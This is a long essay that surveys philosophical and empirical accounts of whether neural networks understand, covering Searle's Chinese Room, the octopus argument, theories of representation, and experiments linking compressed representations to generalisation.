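The boundary is hard to draw even in Freeborn's simplest example. A network with 4,481 parameters learned to assign a number to each point in a block of space. The correct number is zero on the surface of a ring-shaped solid (a torus), negative inside it and positive outside. A separate program then found the surface where the network's numbers were zero and correctly calculated that it had one hole. Freeborn says the network understands this property of the torus, and treats the separate program as part of the system. But a footnote describes the step that extracts the surface as a tool of the human investigator. If the footnote is right, the system never derives the number of holes and so fails the fourth condition.

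### The orbit of Mars

Freeborn also trained two versions of a system on a small set of Brahe's observations of Mars. The set contains 12 oppositions, when Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky, and measurements from ten other dates. Both versions predict the longitude and latitude at which Mars appears on a given date.

The first version fits one curve directly to the recorded longitudes and another to the latitudes. The second version assumes that Mars moves through space on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Training adjusts only a few quantities, including the orbit's size, orientation, period and eccentricity (which is 0 for a circle and higher for a more elongated ellipse). The system calculates where Mars is on the ellipse, subtracts the Earth's position and converts the result into longitude and latitude.

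The direct fit reproduced the recorded positions and could estimate positions between them, but it contains nothing that corresponds to an eccentricity. Freeborn also says it captured the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards. That is doubtful, since 12 oppositions about 26 months apart and a few other dates seem too few to show them. The second version gave an eccentricity of about 0.096 and a period of about 687.05 days. The modern values are about 0.093 and 687 days.

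The second version should also transfer much better to later dates, though Freeborn reports no forecasts for them. The curves in the direct fit consist of straight segments, so after the last segment each angle continues along a straight line, whereas a planet on an ellipse keeps repeating its orbit.

Freeborn raises the objection that the second version succeeded because it was given Kepler's insight in advance and did not discover the ellipse from a neutral starting point. Freeborn replies that scientists also work with a limited range of hypotheses, and that Kepler did not search through all possible curves. On this view, the system's understanding is genuine but conditional on its built-in assumptions being correct.

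The reply partly succeeds. A circle is an ellipse with an eccentricity of 0, so the system could have settled on a circle, and the data ruled this out. But Kepler also had to give up combinations of circles in favour of the ellipse, and the system did not have to make that choice. Measured by description length, most of the model was in place before training, which supplied only a few numbers. Freeborn concedes that it is debatable whether this is a case of understanding in deep learning or in a larger system with much built in, and leaves open whether a more powerful network could manage with fewer assumptions.

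### Fractured understanding

Freeborn concludes that networks often have real understanding but that it is typically fractured. In the ideal scientific case, a few principles that people can write down and check account for many facts. A network more often has a patchwork of rules that each work for some inputs. Its internal variables may not match the natural ones, such as the eccentricity of an orbit. A small change in the input can also switch the network from one rule to another and produce very different behaviour.

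Freeborn borrows a test for this from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part doesn't support the other parts. A student who has memorised that 7 + 5 = 12 learns nothing from it about 8 + 5. If she uses the ordinary method of addition, getting one sum right is a reason to expect her to get the next one right.

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn explains why patchworks should be the normal result. Large networks can fit data in many ways, and can even memorise random labels. Training makes small improvements, which tend to reach rules that work locally before a general one. Once the network gets every training example right, the usual objective does not reward further reorganisation. According to Freeborn, a single rule generally emerges only if training keeps favouring simpler solutions and the subject has a simple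 rule that the network can represent.

Small networks trained only on addition modulo 113, with a penalty on large weights, eventually find a general method. In language models, for which arithmetic is a small part of the training text, Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics", including individual neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range. This contrast fits Freeborn's explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the two kinds of network also differ in size, training data and how they receive numbers. Freeborn allows that this last difference may matter too.

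A patchwork can still be somewhat compact, like the partial rules for the table of sums. Freeborn does not think fracturing rules out understanding, and points out that much human understanding is also piecemeal. For example, someone who catches balls well on Earth would probably miss them on the Moon.

### Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) judge understanding by the mechanisms inside a network. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers by what a model connects.

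Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. A model has it when it forms a feature, usually a direction in the space of a layer's activity, that stands for the thing. This account's main example comes from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who examined the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. One feature responded to pictures, descriptions and the name of the Golden Gate Bridge, and did so in several languages. Other bridges could activate it weakly, but its strongest activity occurred only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

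A feature could be active when the bridge is mentioned without affecting what the model writes. To test whether this one had an effect, Templeton and colleagues fixed its activity at ten times its normal maximum. The model then steered conversations on any topic towards the bridge, and when asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is strong evidence that the feature can influence the output, but weaker evidence about its ordinary role, since activity that strong doesn't occur in normal use.

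Conceptual understanding, as Beckmann and Queloz describe it, doesn't require a layer with few dimensions. A feature is compact in that it replaces many descriptions with one direction. But they explain that a layer can hold more features than it has units, because the directions can overlap slightly and only a few features are active at once. A model with many concepts therefore needs a space with room for many directions, and a sparse autoencoder finds the features by expanding the layer's activity into more dimensions.

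Factual, or "state-of-the-world", understanding connects features to one another. For example, a model might have learned weights that activate its San Francisco feature when its Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, so that it can recall where the bridge is. Some models can also update their record of the facts during use, as one network does when it tracks the board in a game of Othello.

Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. A model has it when it stops relying on memorised cases and develops a compact circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a general computation. This tier comes closest to the claim that compression and generalisation together amount to understanding. The example is again a network that adds modulo 113. Beckmann and Queloz call its understanding "crystallised" because it is fixed once training ends. "Fluid" understanding would mean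 working out a new rule for a new kind of problem. The circuit correctly answers sums held back from training, but it would not work for addition modulo 114, so its success on held-out data shows little about transfer.

Beckmann and Queloz agree with Freeborn that whatever understanding a language model has is mixed with simpler methods. Freeborn mostly describes different rules for different inputs, while Beckmann and Queloz describe several mechanisms that work on the same input at once. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combined an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits to get 95. Researchers have also found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms can override it when the premises are implausible. We therefore can't tell from a model's broad success whether it relies on a few general principles or many rules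 of thumb.

Researchers can sometimes separate the mechanisms behind recitation and reasoning. When Merullo and colleagues removed weights that matter for only a few inputs, models became worse at reciting text word for word but largely kept their ability to reason logically.

The account depends heavily on the methods researchers use to find features and circuits. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think matching these structures to everyday mental categories like belief is too fragile, and want behaviour to play a larger role. Beckmann and Queloz themselves acknowledge a debate over whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model actually has.

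### Three verdicts on one network

Rajpal and Goodman's network shows how far the accounts differ. It predicts the next step of systems of equations it was not trained on, and the activity in its bottleneck is close to three-dimensional.

Tamir and Shech would count the network's success on fresh rotations as reliability and its success on new systems as robustness. The input consists of ten noisy numbers, so a nearly three-dimensional representation suggests that the network has discarded much of the noise. But the number of dimensions doesn't measure sufficiency or minimality, so they would want to estimate those separately. They could say that the network shows more signs of understanding than the version without a bottleneck, which fails on new data, without having to say that it understands.

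Freeborn would first ask which property the network is supposed to understand. The network probably meets the four conditions to some degree for the system's next step, but it doesn't meet them for the system's future course, because it can't continue from its own predictions. Even its understanding of the next step might be shallow. If it has mainly learned to continue recent trends, it has found a real regularity that applies to almost anything that changes smoothly, but it has learned little about the equations.

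Beckmann and Queloz could not tell whether the network understands from its dimensions and its success alone, since a collection of rules of thumb might produce both. They would have grounds for attributing conceptual understanding if directions in the bottleneck represented the three hidden variables and the predictions changed accordingly when researchers altered them. They would attribute principled understanding only if researchers found a compact circuit that computes the next step in the same way for all six systems.

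## The argument that understanding needs meaning, reasons or a mind

Freeborn would credit a network with some understanding if it had the right kind of internal model and used it, and so would Beckmann and Queloz. Other philosophers think a network could have such a model, transfer perfectly and still understand nothing. They disagree about whether it would lack meaning in its internal states, a grasp of reasons, or a mind.

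We can test these objections on an imaginary network that predicts tides. Engineers train it on water heights recorded in Atlantic harbours, but nothing in the data identifies the numbers as water heights. Given a month of numbers from one harbour, it predicts the next day's. Its internal activity depends on only a few quantities, including two angles. One goes round every 12.4 hours, in step with the Moon's effect on the sea, and the other every 12 hours, in step with the Sun's. About once a fortnight the two effects coincide, and the network predicts unusually high tides. Suppose that its compact representation also lets it predict tides in the Pacific, where many harbours have a different daily pattern, and that interventions have confirmed that it uses the angles. The network would then meet every condition of the claim about compression and transfer.

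### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had a stored representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

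Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand:

1. He is alone in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first. The rules identify characters only by their shapes, so he can follow them.
3. He receives a third batch, with rules for which characters to hand back in response.
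4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and the rules a program.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle also answers questions about English stories, and both sets of answers look equally good from outside. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has everything the program could give a computer, so if the program were enough for understanding, he would understand Chinese.

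The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes the narrow conclusion that a program can make a computer appear to understand language without producing real understanding from the broader conclusion that human minds are not computational systems. Only the narrow conclusion matters for the tide network. Someone who knew digits only as shapes could do all the network's calculations by hand and would produce correct predictions without learning that they were about the sea.

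### A shorter rule book

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque used a simpler room to test whether Searle's example depends on an enormous rule book, like the lookup table in Block's machine. The person inside doesn't know how to add. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and a book tells the person what to write in reply.

Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and eventually reaches an entry that gives the total. Levesque agrees that this person isn't adding. But the book would have 10^200 entries, so, like Block's table, it could never exist.

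Book B is the size of a pamphlet and contains four short procedures and a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums. To combine 7 with 058, for example, the person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. They then look up 1 and 5, which gives 06, and 0 and 0, which gives 00, so the result is 065. The other procedures repeat this step down each column and then across the columns. Levesque claims that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add and is not just simulating addition.

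A compact rule book can turn looking up answers into a skill, which seems to count in favour of compression. But Levesque concedes that the person using the book may never have heard of addition and need not connect the procedure with numbers. Searle makes a similar point about a computer that prints "4" when someone types in "2 plus 2": it does not know that "4" means 4. Levesque and Searle can therefore agree about what the person in the room knows, but they disagree about what to infer from it, since Levesque claims that nobody could memorise a workable rule book for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese.

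Addition is a favourable case for that inference because rules for manipulating digits settle most of what it is to add. Rules for manipulating the character for "hamburger" don't obviously settle that it refers to hamburgers. Searle's argument also applies to short rule books as well as long ones. Schank's program already used a general representation of restaurants to answer questions about new stories, and Searle says that his conclusion holds for "whatever purely formal principles" a programmer chooses. A compact rule book therefore strengthens the case for practical understanding but doesn't help answer the question of meaning.

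### The systems reply

One common objection to Searle is that the man in the room is only part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the systems reply argue that he would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle responds that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

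The appeal to memorising is the weakest step in Searle's argument. It assumes that a person must understand whatever any part of him understands. But a computer can simulate a second computer that can open files no other program on the first can open, even though the simulated machine is entirely inside the real one. Similarly, a system inside Searle might understand Chinese without enabling him to answer a question about it in English.

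This blocks Searle's inference but doesn't establish that the system understands, and Searle complains that his opponents assert without argument that it does. He adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. Compression accounts exclude the stomach because, unlike the tide network, it contains no compact model that predicts events elsewhere. Searle would reply that the network's numbers are information about the sea only because people treat them that way, and that people could treat the contents of a stomach as information too. Answering him requires explaining how an internal state can be about something regardless of how anyone interprets it.

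### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a language model, which they define as any system trained only to predict strings, such as the next word in a text, can't learn meaning from its training. They take meaning to be the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Text contains only the forms, so they conclude that even a perfect predictor of text would not have learned this relation.

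They illustrate this with a story about an octopus, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and replies to each castaway in the other's place, though it doesn't know what the signals stand for.

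Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked about unfamiliar objects, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this. They therefore consider a harder version, in which the castaways may never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them. This octopus succeeds however unfamiliar the question is, so its performance is no longer evidence that its messages are meaningless. Anyone who still thinks they are meaningless has to identify something other than performance that the octopus lacks.

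The tide network is in much the same position as the octopus. It has received only columns of numbers, and something other than the sea could have produced the same pattern. If engineers connected it to such a source, its calculations would not change.

Searle's argument would still apply if the network were connected to a camera or a tide gauge. He considered a similar case, a robot with a television camera, and replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that sensors are not enough, but for a different reason. Linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog links one representation to another, and does not explain how the image comes to be about dogs. They think that sensors are unnecessary too, because training can make a network's representations be about things in the world.

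### Meaning from training

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories that philosophers developed for brains. On these theories, an internal state represents something if it meets three conditions:

- The state carries information about the thing because of a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire.
- The system uses the state because of the information it carries.
- The state has the function of carrying that information, so it can do so badly.

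The third condition makes mistakes possible. A heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, evolution selected certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. When they respond to an optical illusion with no edge in it, they misrepresent what is there.

In a neural network, training takes the place of evolution. The Moon moves the sea, harbour staff record the sea's height, and training adjusts the network to predict those records. This connection with the Moon is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they have learned about it from others. Training strengthened the network's lunar angle because the angle improved predictions. If the angle later stopped tracking the Moon, the network would be misrepresenting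 the Moon, even if nobody noticed.

It is hard to tell whether training selected the angle because it tracks the Moon or only because it tracks a rhythm in the numbers, since the same rhythm with a different cause would have produced the same angle. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model's immediate function is to predict the next word, which concerns only text. Their clearest example of a further function comes from a later stage of training, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred ones more probable. If people prefer accurate answers, the model's success depends on facts about the world, and training selects internal states that track those facts.

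This is a good argument, but people can reward only what they believe to be accurate, so where they share a mistake, the training favours a state that tracks their mistaken belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about training on prediction alone, which they think can select for states about the world in limited domains. Only this weaker argument applies to the tide network.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't make compactness and transfer sufficient for meaning. Beckmann and Queloz point out that efficient compression requires internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data, so correlation alone doesn't make a variable *about* its cause. A variable's function comes from the network's history. If a random number generator happened to produce a copy of the tide network's weights, the copy would be just as compact and would transfer just as well, but its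 states would mean nothing on theories of this kind, because no selection would have given them a function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything, and they think meaningful internal states are unlikely to be sufficient for understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what is gained by showing that a model's states refer to the world if this isn't evidence that the model understands language. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the gain is that learning from text doesn't by itself rule out that a network understands. Anyone who claims that it does understand still has to show that it does something suitable with what its states mean.

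### The ability to handle reasons

When a tide is unusually high because the Sun and Moon are pulling along the same line, a state that represents the Moon could help a network to predict the tide without giving it any grasp of why the tide is high. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), analyses this kind of understanding as a set of abilities to follow, give and apply explanations.

| Ability | Example | Does the tide network have it? |
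|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Learn from a book that the Sun and Moon are in line | No, it accepts only heights |
| Explain in one's own words | Tell a friend why the tide is so high | No, it produces only heights |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | They are in line, so the tide will be unusually high | Partly: it predicts this when the angles match |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | They are at right angles, so the tide will be unusually small | Partly, in the same way |
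| Give the reason for the conclusion | The tide is unusually high because they are in line | Partly: it works out the angles from past heights |
| Give a similar reason for a similar conclusion | The tide is unusually small because they are at right angles | Partly, in the same way |

The answer in four rows is only "partly" because the network calculates angles from heights and heights from angles without treating either as the reason for the other. It would do the same with a quantity that merely accompanied high tides, so it may also lack causal knowledge.

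Tamir and Shech's idea of robustness comes partly from Hills's requirement that people who understand something can handle similar cases. Hills thinks understanding requires this ability but knowledge does not, since someone can know a fact without being able to judge a new case correctly. But this is only one of six abilities Hills lists, and a network that transfers perfectly could lack the others.

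Language models can at least produce explanations and answer questions about them. Suppose one were attached to the tide network and recited a textbook account of high tides whatever the angles were. Its explanations would be correct, but they wouldn't depend on how the combined system reached its predictions. The system would have a much better claim to understanding if its explanations depended on the angles it used for its predictions, so that changing an angle changed both the explanation and the forecast. Nothing seems to prevent a machine from working like this, but we couldn't tell whether it did from the number of dimensions in its representation.

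Hills's list also applies only to understanding *why*. An experienced sailor may judge the tide well without being able to explain it, and philosophers who count this as understanding can say that the network has something similar.

### Conditions for ideal understanding

Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, propose five necessary conditions for understanding something to the highest conceivable extent. The person needs a theory that represents the phenomenon accurately enough, that is intelligible to her, and from which she can extract enough truths. She must also have reasonable grounds for endorsing the theory, and it must fit with the rest of what she accepts.

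Transfer is evidence of accuracy, and it is also relevant to intelligibility, because Hubert and Malfatti count being able to use a theory as part of finding it intelligible. The other part is knowing what the world is like according to the theory, including what things are made of. The tide network can use its two angles, but neither its low dimension nor its transfer is evidence that it represents the Moon as a body made of rock.

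A network can also partly match a scientist's ability to extract truths from an idealised model. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules exert no forces on one another, which isn't true of any real gas. A scientist who understands the law can use it without forming false beliefs because she knows which parts are idealised. A network may get true predictions from a simplified model, but it doesn't need to distinguish the simplifications from the rest to do so.

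Neither low dimension nor generalisation shows whether a system has reasonable grounds for its answers. Hubert and Malfatti imagine a doctor in January 2020 who examines a patient carefully and correctly diagnoses a seasonal cold. A few hours earlier, the World Health Organization had warned doctors that COVID-19 could cause the same symptoms, but she missed the warning because her Wi-Fi was down. Her diagnosis was the best of the possibilities she considered, but not of all those she should have considered. The tide network can be right without having considered any alternatives. Its success gives the engineers grounds for trusting its model, but the network doesn't endorse anything.

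The tide network also has no counterpart to fit, because it has no other beliefs for its model to agree or conflict with. Newton's contemporaries could calculate with his law of gravitation, but the law made distant bodies attract each other, and many of them believed, with Descartes, that bodies act on each other only by contact. Hubert and Malfatti argue that scientists who gave up this belief would have understood gravitation better than those who kept it, even if both groups calculated equally well. Unlike the tide network, a large language model represents many subjects, so one could at least ask how well its representations of them fit together.

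These gaps don't prove that the tide network understands nothing, because a system can fall short of ideal understanding and still understand a good deal. However, Hubert and Malfatti hold that any degree of understanding requires a theory to fit to some extent. They also argue that it is unreasonable to require novel predictions even for ideal understanding, though they expect someone who understands climate change to predict correctly whether temperatures will rise. So someone could accept their account and think that understanding doesn't require success on very unfamiliar data.

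### The requirement of a mind

Some philosophers hold that understanding is a mental state, so nothing without a mind can understand. Searle says in a note that understanding implies having mental states. He thinks brains produce these states through their biology, as plants carry out photosynthesis through theirs. He allows that people might build a machine that understands, but says it would need causal powers equal to the brain's, which running a program would not supply. He sees no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone wet.

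Searle also imagines running a program with water pipes and valves instead of a computer. The tide network's effective dimension, description length and transfer depend only on the pattern of numbers, so they would be the same if someone built the network out of pipes. If the pipes would understand nothing, these properties can't be sufficient for understanding.

A real machine comes close to this. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a mechanical tide predictor that added together the motions of several wheels, each turning in time with one component of the tide. Its operators could set it for different harbours, yet hardly anyone would say it understood tides. Defenders of compression can reply that the understanding belonged to the people who worked out the components and settings, whereas the tide network found its angles during training. But this reply makes the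 network's history matter as well as its structure. If they think structure alone is sufficient, they have to accept that an exact mechanical copy of the trained network would also understand tides.

They can reasonably accept this. Wheels and pipes don't look like things that understand, but neither do individual brain cells, and someone who had never met a living person would probably not guess what a brain could do. The intuition about pipes is therefore weak evidence. It would be much stronger if Searle could say which causal powers of the brain matter and why pipes lack them, but he treats that as a question for science.

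Another version of the requirement is that understanding involves the experience of suddenly seeing how things fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Henk de Regt with arguing that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, can have the feeling without understanding. But his argument doesn't refute the view that only conscious beings can understand, because a conscious person may understand something without having that feeling.

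Tamir and Shech reply that insisting on a mind risks begging the question about machines. They suggest that the potential to understand may be part of what makes something a mind. If so, we may need to find out whether a machine understands before we can say whether it has a mind, and it would be circular to make having a mind a requirement for understanding. This is a good reply to anyone who simply assumes that machines can't understand. It doesn't answer Searle, who argues for his conclusion with the Chinese Room, so his critics have to find a fault in that argument.

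Tamir and Shech's account does not commit them to machine consciousness, and they say that trained networks are not minded agents. Freeborn's conditions do not require consciousness either. If the tide network feels nothing, that would not be an objection to either account.

### Disputes about the word "understanding"

Some of these disagreements are about which concept deserves the name "understanding", and they would disappear if people used a different word for each concept. Suppose everyone called the tide network's achievement "modelling" and reserved "understanding" for conscious beings who can give reasons. Freeborn and a philosopher who thinks understanding requires consciousness could then agree about everything the network does and lacks.

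Searle had already agreed with critics that understanding has many kinds and degrees ("of course, of course"), but he insisted that some things clearly lack it, such as his adding machine. He also thought there was nothing to discuss if computers understand only in the metaphorical sense in which an automatic door "understands instructions". He was attacking the claim, which he found in the work of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people. Someone can credit the tide network with practical understanding without claiming anything so strong.

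Other disagreements would remain whatever words people used. One is whether the network's lunar angle represents the Moon independently of anyone's interpretation, which depends partly on what training selected it for. Another is whether a system could follow, give and apply explanations without being conscious. Evidence about what language models can do bears on this, but it would not settle whether those models are conscious. It is even harder to settle whether running the right program is enough to produce a mind, because Searle grants that a system without a mind could behave identically.

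The choice of word also has practical consequences. If engineers tell a harbour master that their network understands tides, she may expect it to warn her when a storm will push the water far above the predicted height. The network has no information about the weather, so it would give its usual forecast.

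## Whether low dimension is what makes a network generalise

Researchers can test whether a network transfers *because* its representation is compact, but they first have to specify the proposed cause. The cause might be that the representation has few dimensions, that it has as many dimensions as the task needs, or that the network has removed variation irrelevant to the task. Most of the experiments measure effective dimension, which doesn't by itself distinguish between these possibilities.

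### The dispute over compression during training

Researchers first argued about this in terms of mutual information. After Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the information bottleneck to deep learning, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information a small network's hidden layers held about the input during training. According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021), this information rose at first and then fell until training ended. The training objective did not require this fall, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the network's success on new data to it.

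Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that the fall depended on the type of unit. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used tanh units, which squash activity into the range from −1 to 1, so that large activities become almost indistinguishable. Layers of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, showed no compression. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) also describes two networks that both failed to compress but generalised very differently.

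Later measurements only partly supported Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's explanation. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used a more sensitive estimator and found compression with several types of unit, but only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculated the information exactly in networks whose units could take only a limited set of values, and found compression in the last hidden layer with tanh units but in no hidden layer with ReLU units.

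A layer can lose information without drawing its points closer together. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which the network scatters the images of each class around a centre and noise then blurs their positions. If the scatter and the noise are both Gaussian, the layer's information about which image of the class it received is ½ log₂(1 + scatter variance/noise variance) bits per dimension. Because only the ratio matters, a layer keeps half a bit per dimension whether its scatter and noise are both 1 or both 0.1, although its clusters are ten times tighter in the second case.

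Adilova and colleagues then trained about 500 networks and found that the relation between information and tight clustering was not linear and even reversed under some training settings. They suspect that how well a network generalises affects both quantities. They also point to reversible networks, whose layers let one recover the input exactly from the output. These networks lose no information about the input and still perform as well as the best conventional designs, so compression in the information-theoretic sense can't be necessary for generalisation.

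### Rajpal and Goodman's bottleneck

Rajpal and Goodman's experiment looks like more direct evidence, because without its bottleneck the network failed even on new rotations of the systems it was trained on. They trained it on data from the Lorenz system (a simplified model of convection), the Rössler system and Sprott B, all of which are chaotic. The new systems were the Chen system, Sprott A and a Lissajous curve, which repeats. Rajpal and Goodman sampled the six systems at rates that made them about equally hard to predict, and could make the task harder by sampling less often.

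With the bottleneck, the networks predicted new systems about as well as fresh rotations of the old ones. The median ratio of the two errors across the trained networks was just below 1. The networks may have learned something deep that the systems share, or mainly how to continue recent trends.

The comparison shows less about narrowness than it seems to, because a bottleneck of ten units rules out no prediction that the network without a bottleneck could make. Rajpal and Goodman describe both trainable layers as linear. Each bottleneck unit computes a weighted sum of the 500 recurrent units' activities, and each of the ten outputs computes a weighted sum of the bottleneck units' activities. Each output is therefore a weighted sum of the 500 activities, as it is in the network without a bottleneck. Conversely, ten bottleneck units can carry any ten such sums to the outputs, one per unit.

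The difference must come from how the researchers found the weights. They trained the bottleneck gradually by backpropagation, on one random rotation after another, but fitted the final layer by ridge regression, which calculates all the weights at once and penalises large ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that gradual training helps a network generalise than that a narrow layer does.

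The same reasoning explains why the error was lowest when the bottleneck was as wide as the input. With three units, the predictions can vary in only three of the ten output directions, whatever the weights. A random rotation spreads the signal over all ten, so on average these predictions can capture at most 30 per cent of its variance. Each further unit raises the limit by 10 percentage points until there are ten. Extra units beyond ten can't raise it further, and the error rose slightly when they were added.

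Rajpal and Goodman report that the activity in the ten-unit bottleneck was nevertheless about three-dimensional. This can be true only for one rotation at a time. If the activity stayed in the same three dimensions for every rotation, a fixed final layer would always place its predictions in the same three output directions. For a single rotation, the result follows from accurate prediction. With ten bottleneck units and ten outputs, the bottleneck's activity is effectively the prediction in different coordinates, and an accurate prediction of a three-dimensional signal is itself three-dimensional. In this network, the low dimension seems to be a consequence of success, whereas the claim makes it the cause.

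The abstract calls the bottleneck "necessary" for generalisation on this task, but the discussion leaves to future work whether a network could generalise in this way without a compressed representation. The more cautious position is right, since other ways of training the same weights might work just as well.

### Causal emergence

Rajpal and Goodman also asked what changes inside the bottleneck as the network learns. They used a measure of causal emergence, which is the degree to which a summary of a system predicts its own future better than the system's parts do. In a flock of birds, for example, the position of the flock's centre may predict where the flock is going better than any single bird does. The measure is

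$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{i=1}^{500} I(Y_t^i; V_{t+1})$$

Here *V* is the summary, the first three principal components of the bottleneck's activity, and *Yⁱ* is the activity of one recurrent unit. The first term is the information the summary's present state gives about its next state. The second adds up the information each unit separately gives about that next state.

Suppose the summary gives 2 bits about its own future. If the system has four parts that give 0.25 bits each, Ψ is 1. If it has 500 parts that give 0.1 bits each, Ψ is −48, because the sum counts shared information once for every part that carries it. A positive value establishes emergence, but a negative value in a large system doesn't rule it out. Rajpal and Goodman therefore compare each value with the network's value after the first round of training.

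Ψ fell early in training and then rose to its highest value, while the prediction error fell throughout. The recurrent units never changed, so Ψ changed only because the bottleneck selected different combinations of their activity. Rajpal and Goodman interpret the fall as memorising and the rise as generalising, and compare the turning point to grokking. But the error fell steadily, with no sudden late drop, so the only evidence for the comparison is the change in Ψ.

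The two terms of Ψ also correlated with error in opposite directions. Networks whose summaries predicted their own future well made smaller errors, but among networks equal in this respect, those whose individual units predicted the summary well made larger errors. The best representations thus tended to be stable and spread across many units. These are correlations across trained networks, and Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

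The researchers found a similar fall and rise in recordings from two brain regions of eight rats learning a maze. They took *V* from a separate network that they trained to predict each rat's position and velocity from its brain activity, so the result depends partly on what that network extracted. They did not test whether the rats could generalise to another maze.

### Dimension over the course of training

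In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, dimension does not simply fall as abilities appear, as we might expect if low dimension caused generalisation. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained six small transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. Billa measured dimension with RankMe, which, like the participation ratio, equals D when D directions share the variation equally.

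For every task, the dimension collapsed within the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then partly recovered. Accuracy on the harder tasks improved only afterwards. On modular arithmetic of medium difficulty, the smallest network passed 50 per cent accuracy after 6,500 steps and the largest after 3,500. The lowest dimension for modular arithmetic was about 2 at every network size, while for multiplication it rose with network size. Billa suggests that this minimum reflects how many dimensions a task requires, but the multiplication results fit that idea badly, because the task stays the same when the network gets larger.

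Billa reports that the collapse in dimension came before the ability in every hard case, but this is weaker evidence of a connection than it sounds. The collapse always happened in the first thousand steps, and the hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn, so the collapse had to come first. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the dimension did not predict which the network would learn sooner. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the collapse preceded the ability to solve ordering puzzles by about 49,000 steps, which leaves time for many other causes. The small networks' test problems also came from the same source as their training problems, so those results concern ordinary generalisation, not transfer.

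Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed larger language models for longer. After the initial collapse, the dimension of the final layer's activity grew two- to threefold, while the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in their training text. The dimension then shrank again, and the models became better at answering factual questions and using longer stretches of text. This last phase fits the idea that compression supports generalisation.

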